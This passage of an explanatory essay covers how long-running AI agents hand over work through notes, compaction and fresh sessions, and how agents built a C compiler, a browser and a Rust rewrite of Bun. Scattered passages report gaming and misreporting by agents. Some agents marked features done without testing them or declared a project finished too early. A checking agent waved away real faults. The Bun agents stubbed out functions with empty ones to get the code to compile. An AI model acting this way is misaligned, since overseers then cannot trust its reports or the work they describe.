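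Anthropic's remedy starts with a first session that sets up the project. The agent expands the user's request into a list of features, over 200 for the chatbot website, each with instructions for checking it. For example, clicking "New Chat" should make a new conversation appear in the sidebar. The agent initially marks every feature as failing. It also writes a setup script, opens a progress file, and saves a first version in Git, a tool that records changes to a project's files.

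A later session then goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the feature list and the progress notes. Since the list shows which features still fail, the agent is less likely to mistake a half-built product for a finished one.
2. It inspects the files and the history of recent changes, so it does not have to guess what the previous session did.
3. It chooses one feature, which keeps it from starting the whole application at once.
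4. It builds that feature.
5. It tests the feature by using the program as a customer would. Agents otherwise often mark features as complete without checking that they work from start to finish, according to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.
6. It records the result and saves the code in a state that another developer could build on without cleaning up first.

Notes also need to record failed approaches. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Anthropic researcher Mishra-Sharma (2026) warns that without this record, later sessions will try the same approaches again. He had an agent rewrite a cosmology program, and his sample note names a method that failed, why it failed, and the method that replaced it.

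OpenAI's advice is similar. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee describes giving the coding agent Codex an empty project and asking for a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. It worked from four files:

- A specification fixed the target, so that the agent would not build something impressive that nobody had asked for.
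- A plan divided the work into milestones with a test for each, and recorded decisions so that the agent would not keep reversing them.
- A set of working rules told it to repair failures before moving on and not to expand the job.
- A status file listed progress, reasons for decisions and known problems, so that a person could leave for hours and still understand what had happened.

OpenAI considers these files the most important part of the method. But this was a single run with no comparison, and the result was not ready for real use.

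### Checking the work and stopping at the right time

Written records help little if they are wrong, and agents tend to judge their own work too kindly. Anthropic's later post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a separate agent that checks the work by clicking through the running program and reporting faults. Before each stretch of work, the working agent and the checking agent agree on written criteria for "done", and one stretch had 27 of them. The checking agent was also too lenient at first. It would find a real problem and then decide it was unimportant, and an engineer had to revise its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable.

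The engineer compared this harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but it produced a game the engineer could play, while the characters in the single agent's version did not respond to the controls. However, the harness ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction, so the improvement probably came from planning and independent checks rather than better handovers. The comparison also covered only one project.

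Agents may stop too early for other reasons. Mishra-Sharma describes sending an agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished, up to 20 times in his example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window, which engineers call context anxiety. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent with a handover file. This solved the problem but used more time and tokens.

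Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost this habit, so the engineer removed the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stretches, although the agent still attempted too little unless a planning agent had expanded the request first. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Some of the routine above may already be unnecessary for newer models, but a project longer than the context window will still need some kind of record.

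### What compaction loses

Compaction replaces the earlier part of an agent's record with a summary, and the agent continues in the same session. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this makes an agent fail. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three uninterrupted attempts. Then they stopped a successful run partway, had a model summarize the record to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary.

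After this one compaction, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote summaries. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it completed 68.5%. Agents did much worse at searching the web for obscure facts than at repairing software, and the difference grew as the work went on. The table shows average success rates by how much of the run came before the compaction.

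| Share of run before the cut | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, half-finished files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Most of a coding agent's progress is saved in its files, so it isn't lost when the record of its work is summarized. An agent continuing from the three-quarter point with the half-finished files but no record of the earlier work still succeeded 71.9% of the time. Adding a summary raised this to 86.1%, presumably because it explained decisions and rejected options that the files did not. What a search agent has found and ruled out exists only in the record, so the longer it has been searching, the more there is to lose.

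Chen and colleagues also examined failed runs. If a summary left out something essential, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had finished. Other summaries presented a guess as fact, which was more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used up their remaining steps.

The drop from 100% to 56.7% overstates the harm compaction would do in practice. After compaction, agents could take only as many further steps as the original successful run had needed, and even an agent with its full record might sometimes have needed more. The compaction was also severe. Coding records averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens beforehand, so the summaries could be only a few hundred tokens long. No working harness would need to compact so short a record.

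A long project needs many compactions. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated compaction on 147 tasks in simulated phone and office applications, where an agent can look up anything it has forgotten. When the limit on context was between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising it or slightly better. At the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, agents solved 72.8% of the tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Both methods did worse than keeping the full record.

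The damage was greater on longer tasks, as the earlier calculation about accumulating errors would suggest. Agents also became less reliable, solving some tasks in one attempt and failing them in the next. Lost facts cannot fully explain this, because agents could still look them up. Min and colleagues think agents lost track of where they were in the task. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the researchers stopped agents just before the last step. Agents with a summary then ended the task in the required form in 37.3% of the samples, compared with 60.6% for those with the full record and 68.1% for those with only the most recent text.

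This is like Bob reading in Alice's notes that the report is "nearly finished" and not knowing that she has just sent it to the client. Many harnesses keep the last few steps word for word, which should help.

### Handing over to a fresh agent

Bob can read Alice's notes, but no employer could give him a complete record of everything she did. An agent can leave exactly that. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested how much it helps. They interrupted an agent at 181 points during 75 software repairs and had a successor continue with the files alone, or with the files plus the full record, a summary or structured notes. These are the results when the same small model, Qwen, did both halves of the work:

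| What the successor received | Median actions and tool results | Median tokens read in total | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full record | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |

A successor given only the files spent about half its effort working out what its predecessor had already known. Adding the full record made the opening prompt about 12 times as long but halved the successor's total reading, because it no longer had to explore. Notes saved even more reading. The successor needed them most when it took over just after the predecessor had responded to a failed test, because the files do not show what had failed or why the code had changed.

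The effect on success was smaller, and for Qwen the gain from either kind of notes could have been chance. About a third of the repairs were already correct at the handover, so the successor only had to leave them alone. On the 110 unfinished repairs, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24%, depending on the model, and the best form of handover raised this to between 24% and 28%. Better handovers saved these small models a lot of catch-up time on short jobs, but did not make them much more capable.

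Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, found a similar limit with larger models. They gave six models 739 invented tasks to continue, such as managing a customer's order without repeating an address change that an earlier agent had made. To pass a task, a model had to meet all of its 8 to 17 requirements. GPT-5.4 passed 57.9% of the tasks with the full record, 52.1% with structured notes, and 44.7% with only the most recent part of the record, cut to the length of the notes.

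Across the six models, notes closed between 53% and 83% of the gap between having only the recent part of the record and having all of it. GPT-4.1, an older model, wrote all the notes, so better notes might have closed more of the gap. But even with the full record, no model passed more than 58% of the tasks, so a perfect handover would still have left many failures.

### Why many small facts are harder than one big one

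The commenter who proposed the test with Alice and Bob thinks there is a deeper problem than bad notes. Models do well on self-contained puzzles, such as those in programming competitions, and less well on large, peculiar codebases. The commenter thinks this is because a puzzle draws mostly on knowledge that is on the internet and therefore in the model's weights, while the interlocking facts of a peculiar codebase exist nowhere else and must all fit in the context window. The commenter expects models to struggle more, "now and forever", the more of these facts a task requires.

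The commenter thinks people have the opposite strengths. They are worse than models at absorbing an unfamiliar situation in the first few minutes, but there is hardly any limit to what they can absorb over weeks or months.

Five hundred facts about a project fit on a few pages, but they form 124,750 pairs, any of which might matter. Someone who has worked on the project for a year notices when two of the facts conflict. An agent given the same few pages has to work out the connection when it matters, and probably again in the next session.

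*CL-bench Life* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, offers some evidence that giving a model the relevant text is not enough for it to do a task. The paper's 405 tasks come with all the information they require, in material such as group chats, scattered notes and exercise logs. In one task, the model has to work out when and where a book club finally agreed to have dinner, after its members made conflicting demands and changed the plan several times. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. The material averaged only about 19,000 tokens, and its length explained little of the difference in results. In group chats, models often confused who was who.

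However, the researchers wrote the tasks to be hard for leading models and judged each answer against an average of 13 criteria, so a low score is partly a result of the design. Messy chats also differ from a software project, where people have usually tried to keep things in order.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, reached a similar conclusion from trying to use models in his own work. In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he argued that people are valuable employees mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model can do a job passably on the first day and be no better months later. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by stopping each student at the first mistake, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to the next student, who has never played.

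Patel noticed that models do learn within a session. When he rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but it lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended. He doubted that a written summary could preserve it, except perhaps in software, where so much is already text. He wanted continual learning, in which a deployed AI system improves from its own experience and retains those improvements.

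The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing one is a physical skill that nobody could learn from written instructions. Much office work is easier to describe. An editor can write "no rhetorical questions, and cut the first paragraph" and get much of the benefit immediately. Patel's argument applies best to preferences that the editor recognises but cannot put into words.

### What agents can do that newcomers cannot

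Greenblatt thinks that AI agents are already far better than people at taking in a complicated project, as long as somebody has written down its state reasonably clearly. In the earlier model, growing catch-up time stopped people on 40-hour shifts from getting beyond 340 hours of progress. If a worker could catch up a hundred times as fast and everything else stayed the same, the limit would rise to about 38,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. An agent might therefore never need to become familiar with a project, because it could read the whole record at the start of each shift.

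This depends on whether catching up is mostly reading. Byrnes's student of linear algebra needed weeks to learn the concepts in her notes, and reading faster would not have saved her much time. The record also has to fit in the agent's context window, and it will lack anything that nobody wrote down.

That last problem may be smaller when agents have done all the work. Alice writes down a small part of what she thinks, whereas a harness can save every command and result, along with any reasoning the model writes out. But when a company brings agents into an old project, they start with whatever its staff wrote down.

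Developers can also train models to hand over well. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a model writes its own summaries while it works, and training rewards both the work and the summaries if the task succeeds. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a summary's effect depends on many later actions, and perhaps on further summaries, so this approach may penalize a good summary for a later mistake. *RECAP* therefore adds a separate score for each summary.

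Min and colleagues improve summaries without retraining the model. They run an agent several times from the same point, with and without a proposed summary, and count how many more blocked or repeated actions follow with the summary. Another model then uses these comparisons to rewrite the instructions for summarising. Instructions developed with one model also helped a second, which solved more tasks with the summaries than with its full record, so a good summary can evidently remove distractions as well as information.

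AI agents have an advantage here because they can be trained through thousands of measured handovers, which no company could do with its staff. That advantage may not extend to projects lasting months. It may only become clear whether a note was useful when somebody needs it half a year later, and a developer cannot repeat half a year of work thousands of times to find out. Training on short tasks might teach models to write good notes in general, but it could also teach them to leave out anything not needed in the next hour.

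### Longer windows

The simplest way to give an agent familiarity with a task is to make its context window long enough to hold everything relevant. Nobody then has to choose what to keep, and the agent can read the original wording.

The cost rises quickly, though, because the model takes account of the whole record at every step. If each step adds a tokens, the total number of tokens read over n steps is:

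a × n × (n + 1) / 2

An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each of 1,000 steps ends up with a million-token record. Because it rereads the record at every step, it reads about 500 million tokens in total. If the harness compacts the record to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the total falls to about 55 million. Suppliers can store and reuse much of the calculation for unchanged text, which reduces the computation needed for rereading but does not eliminate it.

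A long window may also be hard to use well. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. The failures in *CL-bench Life* occurred with material that would fit easily into any current window, so a longer one would not have prevented them. Longer windows protect against the losses that Chen and colleagues measured, but if the commenter is right about interlocking facts, they don't solve the other problem.

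### Stored memory

An agent can instead keep notes outside the context window and read the relevant ones when it needs them. The progress files that coding agents use are a simple version of this, and larger versions hold thousands of notes that the agent can search. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that one can build a working long-running agent in a single evening with two small files, and that most of what the large companies sell is security and recoverability for such a system.

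The agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic acknowledges in describing its own memory system. Anthropic partly addresses this with a process it calls dreaming, which reorganises the stored notes and corrects mistakes in them. Corrections matter because a wrong note can mislead the agent in every later session, whereas a mistake in the context window disappears when the session ends.

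*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents benefit from experience in professional work. More than 50 specialists helped develop its 120 tasks, which come from 89 occupations and have five levels each. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on what happened in earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

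These results look worse than they are, because an agent that fails one level can't attempt the later ones. An agent that passed three out of every four levels it reached would clear about 46% of all levels and complete 24% of the tasks, close to the best system's results. That system's chance of passing a level may therefore have stayed the same as it gained experience. If later levels are harder, the system could have learned enough to keep up with them, or its general ability may have been sufficient all along.

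To separate learning from ability, researchers need to compare an agent with a copy that forgets. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes this comparison for three models playing unfamiliar games. One version of each agent discards everything after each game, and the others keep their experience in various ways. Employers could run a similar test at little cost by giving an agent the same month of jobs twice, once with its notes and once without.

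### Retraining on a firm's own work

Retraining is the only one of these routes that changes the model. A firm collects its documents, code, messages and finished jobs, ideally with staff's corrections, and continues the model's training on them. The knowledge is then stored in the weights and takes up no room in the context window. If the commenter is right that models handle knowledge better once it is in the weights, retraining should come closest to the familiarity Alice has after a year.

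Training the model on the firm's own material is also the most demanding approach. It can damage abilities the model already had (catastrophic forgetting), so someone has to retest the model after each round. Facts about a firm change every week, and correcting a sentence in a file is much easier than removing an outdated fact from the model's weights. If the training material includes salaries or legal advice, the model may repeat them to staff who should not see them. One firm also has far fewer examples than the internet. It may have a hundred thousand emails but only six product launches, and the judgement the firm most wants to preserve may come from the launches.

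Tests of compaction and notes are little help in judging whether retraining would be worth this trouble, because they mostly change what an agent reads and not what it has learned. A useful trial would give one model the same firm's records in three ways: in its context window, in a searchable memory, and by training them into its weights. It would then compare the results on new jobs at that firm. Some of those jobs would need to depend on connections between many records, because the commenter expects reading to fail there.

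Retraining also creates a handover problem. When a developer releases a better model, the firm has to repeat the training or keep using the old model. Notes are easier to pass on to a new model, but they can also pass on bad habits. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a stronger model usually did worse when it inherited a weaker model's full record than when it worked from its own, even if the earlier work was equally correct. It recommends passing on a summary in such upgrades, although a weaker model that takes over from a stronger one does better with the full record.

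## Large projects that AI agents have done in pieces

In 2026, AI agents wrote a C compiler, a web browser and a new version of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Each project was much too big for one context window, so the work passed through many short sessions. The engineers in charge have described how they divided the work and what went wrong, but all three worked for companies that sell coding agents, so their accounts should be checked against what outsiders found.

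| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines | about 1 million lines |
| Time | two weeks | about a week for the longest run | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | about 2,000 at the peak | about 64 |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | "trillions of tokens" | about $165,000 |
| What agents could check against | test suites and an existing compiler | published web standards and sample images | Bun's own tests and the old code |

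### A compiler in two thousand sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The copies had no internet access, and Carlini specified only a few features of the design.

Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent read the project's notes, chose a job (usually the most obvious one) and claimed it by saving a text file with the job's name. If another agent had already claimed that job, the version control system made it choose a different one. When the agent finished, it merged its code with the other agents' code and deleted the claim, and a new session started. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, which would average less than three hours each if all 16 agents worked around the clock for two weeks.

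Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and how agents received the results. Agents would run tests for hours, so he added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. He also kept the printed results to a few lines to save room in the context window. Late in the project, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he built a system that checked every change automatically.

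The agents could divide the work easily while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. This became hard when they reached the Linux kernel, which works or fails as a whole. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and only the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and an agent could narrow it down by moving some of them back to GCC. This let each agent fix different bugs in different files.

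This is much like the faulty lock in Simon's example. Most of the bugs were already separate problems, but the agents could not work on them separately until they had a signal for each file, similar to the lock's clicks. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding those took a further search. The method also needed a finished compiler that already did the same job.

By the end, the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. New features and repairs still often broke existing features, despite Carlini's efforts. The agents never got the code for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC to fit within 32 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Carlini considered the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

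### How slow are the programs it produces?

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) compared Claude's compiler with GCC by using each to compile SQLite, a widely used database program. Claude's compiler was 1.3 times slower than GCC with optimisation turned off. The SQLite it produced was over 100,000 times slower than GCC's, but only on one database query. A commenter on Greenblatt's estimate of AI time horizons raised the larger figure as an objection, but applied it to the compiler itself.

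That query took 0.047 seconds in the version of SQLite built with GCC and 7,432 seconds in the version built with the new compiler, 158,129 times as long. The whole benchmark of 42 operations took 10.3 seconds with GCC's version and two hours and six minutes with the new compiler's, 737 times as long. The one query took up nearly all of those two hours. Without it, the new compiler's version would have used about nine times as much processor time as GCC's. Simple operations took between one and seven times as long.

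The extreme case was probably caused by a compiler bug that made SQLite do far more work without changing its answers. GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps. It more likely looked each value up in an index, while CCC's version searched a whole table every time. *CCC vs GCC* instead attributes the slowdown to each step being several times slower, compounded over a billion steps. But if every step takes 12 times as long, the whole query takes only 12 times as long, however many steps there are.

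The slowdown is much smaller for other programs. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a program that simulates a simple computer. When built with the new compiler, the program took 2.76 times as long to run as when built with GCC with optimisation turned on, but it ran 12% faster than when built with GCC without optimisation. The compiler is therefore a poor substitute for GCC, but describing it as "100,000 times slower" is misleading.

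Outsiders also found faults unrelated to speed. The "Hello world" example in the project's own instructions did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong places. In the test for *CCC vs GCC*, the compiler accepted all 2,844 of the kernel's C files, but joining the results into one program produced about 40,000 errors. Carlini had reported compiling a kernel that started, so the result may depend on the exact settings and tools.

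Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers and programming languages, was fairly impressed by the compiler, which he called a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*). In his review, published by Modular, he points out that compilers have a well-known structure and clear signs of success or failure, which makes them unusually easy for both people and machines to learn.

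### A browser and the problem of coordination

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, wanted to know whether ten times as much computing power would get ten times as much useful work done. He began with one agent, which lost track of the project and kept declaring success. He then tried several ways of organising a group of agents, which he describes in detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

At first, all agents had equal roles and used one shared file to see what others were doing and claim jobs. An agent had to lock this file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got no more done than one to three would have. Removing the locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. Agents also chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser.

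Carlini's agents also had equal roles and claimed their own jobs, but they had less trouble. One reason may be that they saved each claim in its own file, so they did not all have to wait for a single file. They also had a long list of failing tests, which made it easier to see what needed doing.

Lin next put a single agent in charge of planning, handing out jobs, checking code and merging the results. The agent sometimes stopped handing out work, did jobs itself or claimed too early that the project was finished. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles.

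In the final system, a planning agent is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of it to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one job without knowing about the larger system or talking to other workers, then sends a report to the planner that assigned the job. The report covers what the worker did and any doubts, discoveries or departures from the plan.

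The workers were about as isolated as the participants in Ought's Mosaic sessions, but each had the big advantage of its own copy of the whole program, where it could look up anything it needed. The workers could also use their reports to tell the planner that a job was badly specified, which LaToza's first group of microtask programmers had no way to do.

The system worked best when it tolerated small mistakes. When Lin required every change to be perfect, one typo could hold up the whole project while many agents tried to fix it. He therefore let agents save code with minor errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. The error rate stayed low and steady but rarely reached zero, so Lin recommends a final round of repairs before any release.

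In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) asked how much people had guided the agents. Lin said nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it, but he rewrote the instructions between runs. An early version told agents to implement the web standards, and they spent a lot of time on features that hardly anyone uses. Another early version led to a design that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blamed his own specification for this, but an engineer who knew browsers well might have noticed the problem without being told.

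Cursor had said the agents built the browser from scratch, but programmers soon disputed this. On the forum Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that the browser used existing components to read web pages and run JavaScript, some of them from Servo, a browser begun by Mozilla. He or she also noted that the published code did not compile. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen these components themselves, because he had never specified which parts they should write. When Lin demonstrated the browser in January 2026, it could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, with JavaScript turned off.

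One critic responded by building a simpler browser with a single agent. The browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's, according to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026). It uses no outside Rust components and displays ordinary web pages. The two browsers have different features, but the comparison is a good reason not to measure agents' achievements in lines of code. It also suggests that one person who keeps the whole project in mind can save a lot of work.

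### Moving Bun to another language

Jarred Sumner began writing Bun in the language Zig in 2021. Many of Bun's later crashes came from mistakes in releasing memory, which programmers in Zig have to manage themselves. The language Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used one of Anthropic's unreleased models to translate the code in 11 days.

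Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of stored data and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read both documents himself and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

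The work used about 50 automated workflows. In most of them, one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. This lack of context was useful because reviewers who had not read the author's reasoning could not be persuaded by it. One reviewer found code that had compiled without errors but released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

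After the agents had translated every file, the Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents. The agents then worked on the failing tests. Bun's tests make over a million individual checks, and they are written in TypeScript, so they worked for both the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

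Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the workflows. Early on, agents working in the same folder undid one another's changes, so he restricted the commands they could use. Later, when he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. Fixing each function himself would have taken far too long, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problem stopped within hours.

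By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. All 19 have since been fixed, but there may be others that nobody has found. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust removed the check, along with the instruction, from the version released to users.

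Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, doubted that the tests were good enough. He had long disliked Bun's code and had fallen out with its team. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that if the tests had missed so many bugs in the Zig version, passing them could not show that a million lines of Rust that no person had reviewed were correct. Sumner read a lot of the new code, but he could not have read all of it in 11 days.

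Kelley is right that passing the tests does not show the new version is free of bugs. But Sumner only wanted the new version to behave like the old one. The tests were good evidence that it did, and where there were no tests, the agents had the original code to follow. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

Sumner estimated that people would need full knowledge of the code, but most of his agents had very little. An agent translating one file needed that file and the two guides. Sumner had five years of familiarity with Bun, and he put some of that knowledge into the guides and used the rest to judge whether the work was going well. Similarly, in the earlier payroll example, one employee who stays can do the planning and fitting while newcomers build the modules.

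### Why cheap tests matter so much

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated that the time horizon at 50% success was about 20 times longer on software tasks that take little effort to check and need few new ideas than on METR's collection of tasks. He thought the ratio could easily be over 100, although he had previously expected about four. He thought the horizon at 90% success would be far shorter on these software tasks, perhaps hours or days.

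His explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and keep working until its program passes them. It will still make bad decisions, but failed tests reveal many of them, so the agent can try again. On other tasks, a mistake may go unnoticed and spoil everything built on top of it.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the project. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after about 69 steps. If the agent still makes mistakes at this rate, but tests reveal 95% of them and it fixes those, only 0.05% of steps leave a lasting mistake. The agent can then complete about 1,386 steps with the same chance of success, 20 times as many as without tests. If the tests reveal 99% of mistakes, it can complete about 100 times as many.

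The result also depends on how success is judged. If the finished program is judged by the same tests, mistakes they cannot detect do not count as failures. A customer who ran into those mistakes would judge the agent's horizon to be much shorter.

Tests can replace some of the familiarity with the code that a newcomer lacks. Suppose Alice knows that an odd line must stay, and she writes a test for the behaviour it protects. If Bob later deletes the line, the test will fail and he can put the line back, even if he never learns why it is needed. But Alice has to write the test before she leaves, and it covers only the behaviour she thought to test.

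Checks that are easy to run also help developers train models, which could be another reason for the long horizons. Greenblatt thinks the checks matter more while the agent is working. In his view, agents are much better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks only the developer can score, and the further drop in performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller.

### Could a crowd of newcomers do the same?

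The commenter who suggested the decomposed time horizon, which measures how short the shifts of replaceable people could be, explained the same results differently. A large team of people who hardly knew these projects could also do them one failing test at a time, as in the commenter's earlier example of rewriting a program. The agents' success would then be better evidence that the projects are transferable than that the agents are capable. The commenter thought transferability was the main reason agents succeeded on the longest tasks. Searching for security flaws is similar, because many people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads.

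The compiler fits this description well, since its sessions were short and began with no memory of the project. A crowd would still have been impractical, because replacing each session with one day of a contractor's work would have taken about eight person-years. Agents can make a project worth doing just by being cheap, even if a patient crowd could do the same work.

Greenblatt accepted that the horizon might be only a few days by the commenter's measure, so the two explanations overlap. One emphasises that agents can see their mistakes, and the other that the work divides into small jobs. Tests often help with both, which makes the explanations hard to separate. They lead to different expectations in some cases:

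| | If seeing mistakes matters most | If dividing the work matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | improves once somebody finds a way to check it | stays low, because nobody knows the whole program |
| Behaviour that no test covers | many mistakes | many mistakes |
| Work with tests that is hard to divide | good results | poor results |
| Work without tests that is easy to divide | poor results | fairly good results |

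Both explanations predict mistakes where there are no tests, and the projects fit that prediction. The compiler's tests checked whether programs gave the right answers but not how long they took, and one SQLite query took two hours to give the right answer. Nobody seems to have tested the compiler on a fresh installation. The Bun agents made fewer known mistakes of this kind, but they were translating existing code, which already contained the right behaviour even where there was no test for it. Most of their mistakes occurred where a faithful translation gave the wrong result.

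The evidence on code quality is mixed. Greenblatt gave his own agents two software projects that would have taken people three to 30 years. He thought the agents did three to 12 months of useful work on them, but the code was poor. He later found methods that he believes would have made most of it acceptable. Carlini assigned one agent to remove duplicated code and another to criticise the design, but the result was still well below an expert's standard.

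Lin had more success with a later version of the browser, whose agents reorganised the whole program into separate parts. The code was badly broken at first but worked again within days. A crowd of newcomers probably could not have done this without someone who understood the whole design, so the planning agents presumably understood it well enough. Browsers have a well-documented structure, though, which may have made the parts easier to identify.

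Sumner says his team finds the new Bun code very similar to the old. The agents preserved the old structure, so the programmers kept what Naur would have called their theory of the program. In Aghayi and LaToza's experiment, too, newcomers working in small pieces wrote decent code after the researchers had prepared the design. Poor code may therefore have less to do with short shifts than with starting without a good design.

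Work that has tests but is hard to divide gives the commenter's explanation some support. Carlini's agents could always check whether the kernel worked, but 16 of them were no more useful than one until GCC let them work on separate files. Greenblatt also tried a research task in which the agents had to improve something already highly optimised. Their results were easy to check, but they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They could learn from a test that an idea had failed, but not what to try next. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

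Greenblatt's attempts to automate AI safety research had fewer clear tests. His agents could often do straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, and the main obstacle was poor judgement. Some of their mistakes on his software projects would have been obvious even to someone who barely knew the project, so the agents might still have made them if they had known it better. He expected 15 minutes of advice a day to help a lot, although the agents were not especially good at using it.

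Research is usually hard both to divide and to test, so these results cannot show which difficulty matters more. A better comparison would be a long job that is easy to hand over but has no automatic check, such as translating a technical manual. If agents did this well in short sessions, ease of division would probably matter more, but if small errors in meaning built up from chapter to chapter, the lack of tests would be the more likely cause.

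## Which jobs this opens to automation

A job is ongoing, unlike a project such as writing a compiler, which ends once the compiler works. An accountant closes the books every month, answers the bank's questions in between, and uses what she learns from each task in the others. An AI agent might do each of these tasks well after a good briefing and still be unable to replace her, because whoever wrote the briefings would need to know most of what she knows.

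### Why people still write their own emails

In spring 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take far less time than that to write, yet people still wrote them. *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, an essay for Epoch AI, looks for the reason in messages its author had received over the previous year. To answer one about a possible job, an AI system would have to know whether the author wanted the job and had time for a call. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would need to know what the two people had said. To advise someone who wanted to do similar research, it would need to know how Epoch AI works internally.

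A company can easily let an agent see a calendar. Giving it access to in-person conversations is harder, because the company would have to record them, and many staff and clients would object. The essay cites Cotra's summary of the general problem, which is that real tasks seldom come with all the necessary context.

Catching up can therefore take much longer than the task. Alice's next email may be about something else, so a newcomer may have to catch up again for each one.

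Context is only part of the explanation. The Epoch AI author thought it probably mattered more that METR's tasks come mostly from software, and also pointed to reliability. If one extends METR's curve far enough, a model that completes hour-long tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than a minute. By the same rough rule, which divides task length by a hundred, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer who cannot risk sending a client a wrong answer may keep even short, self-contained tasks with people.

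### What holds a job together

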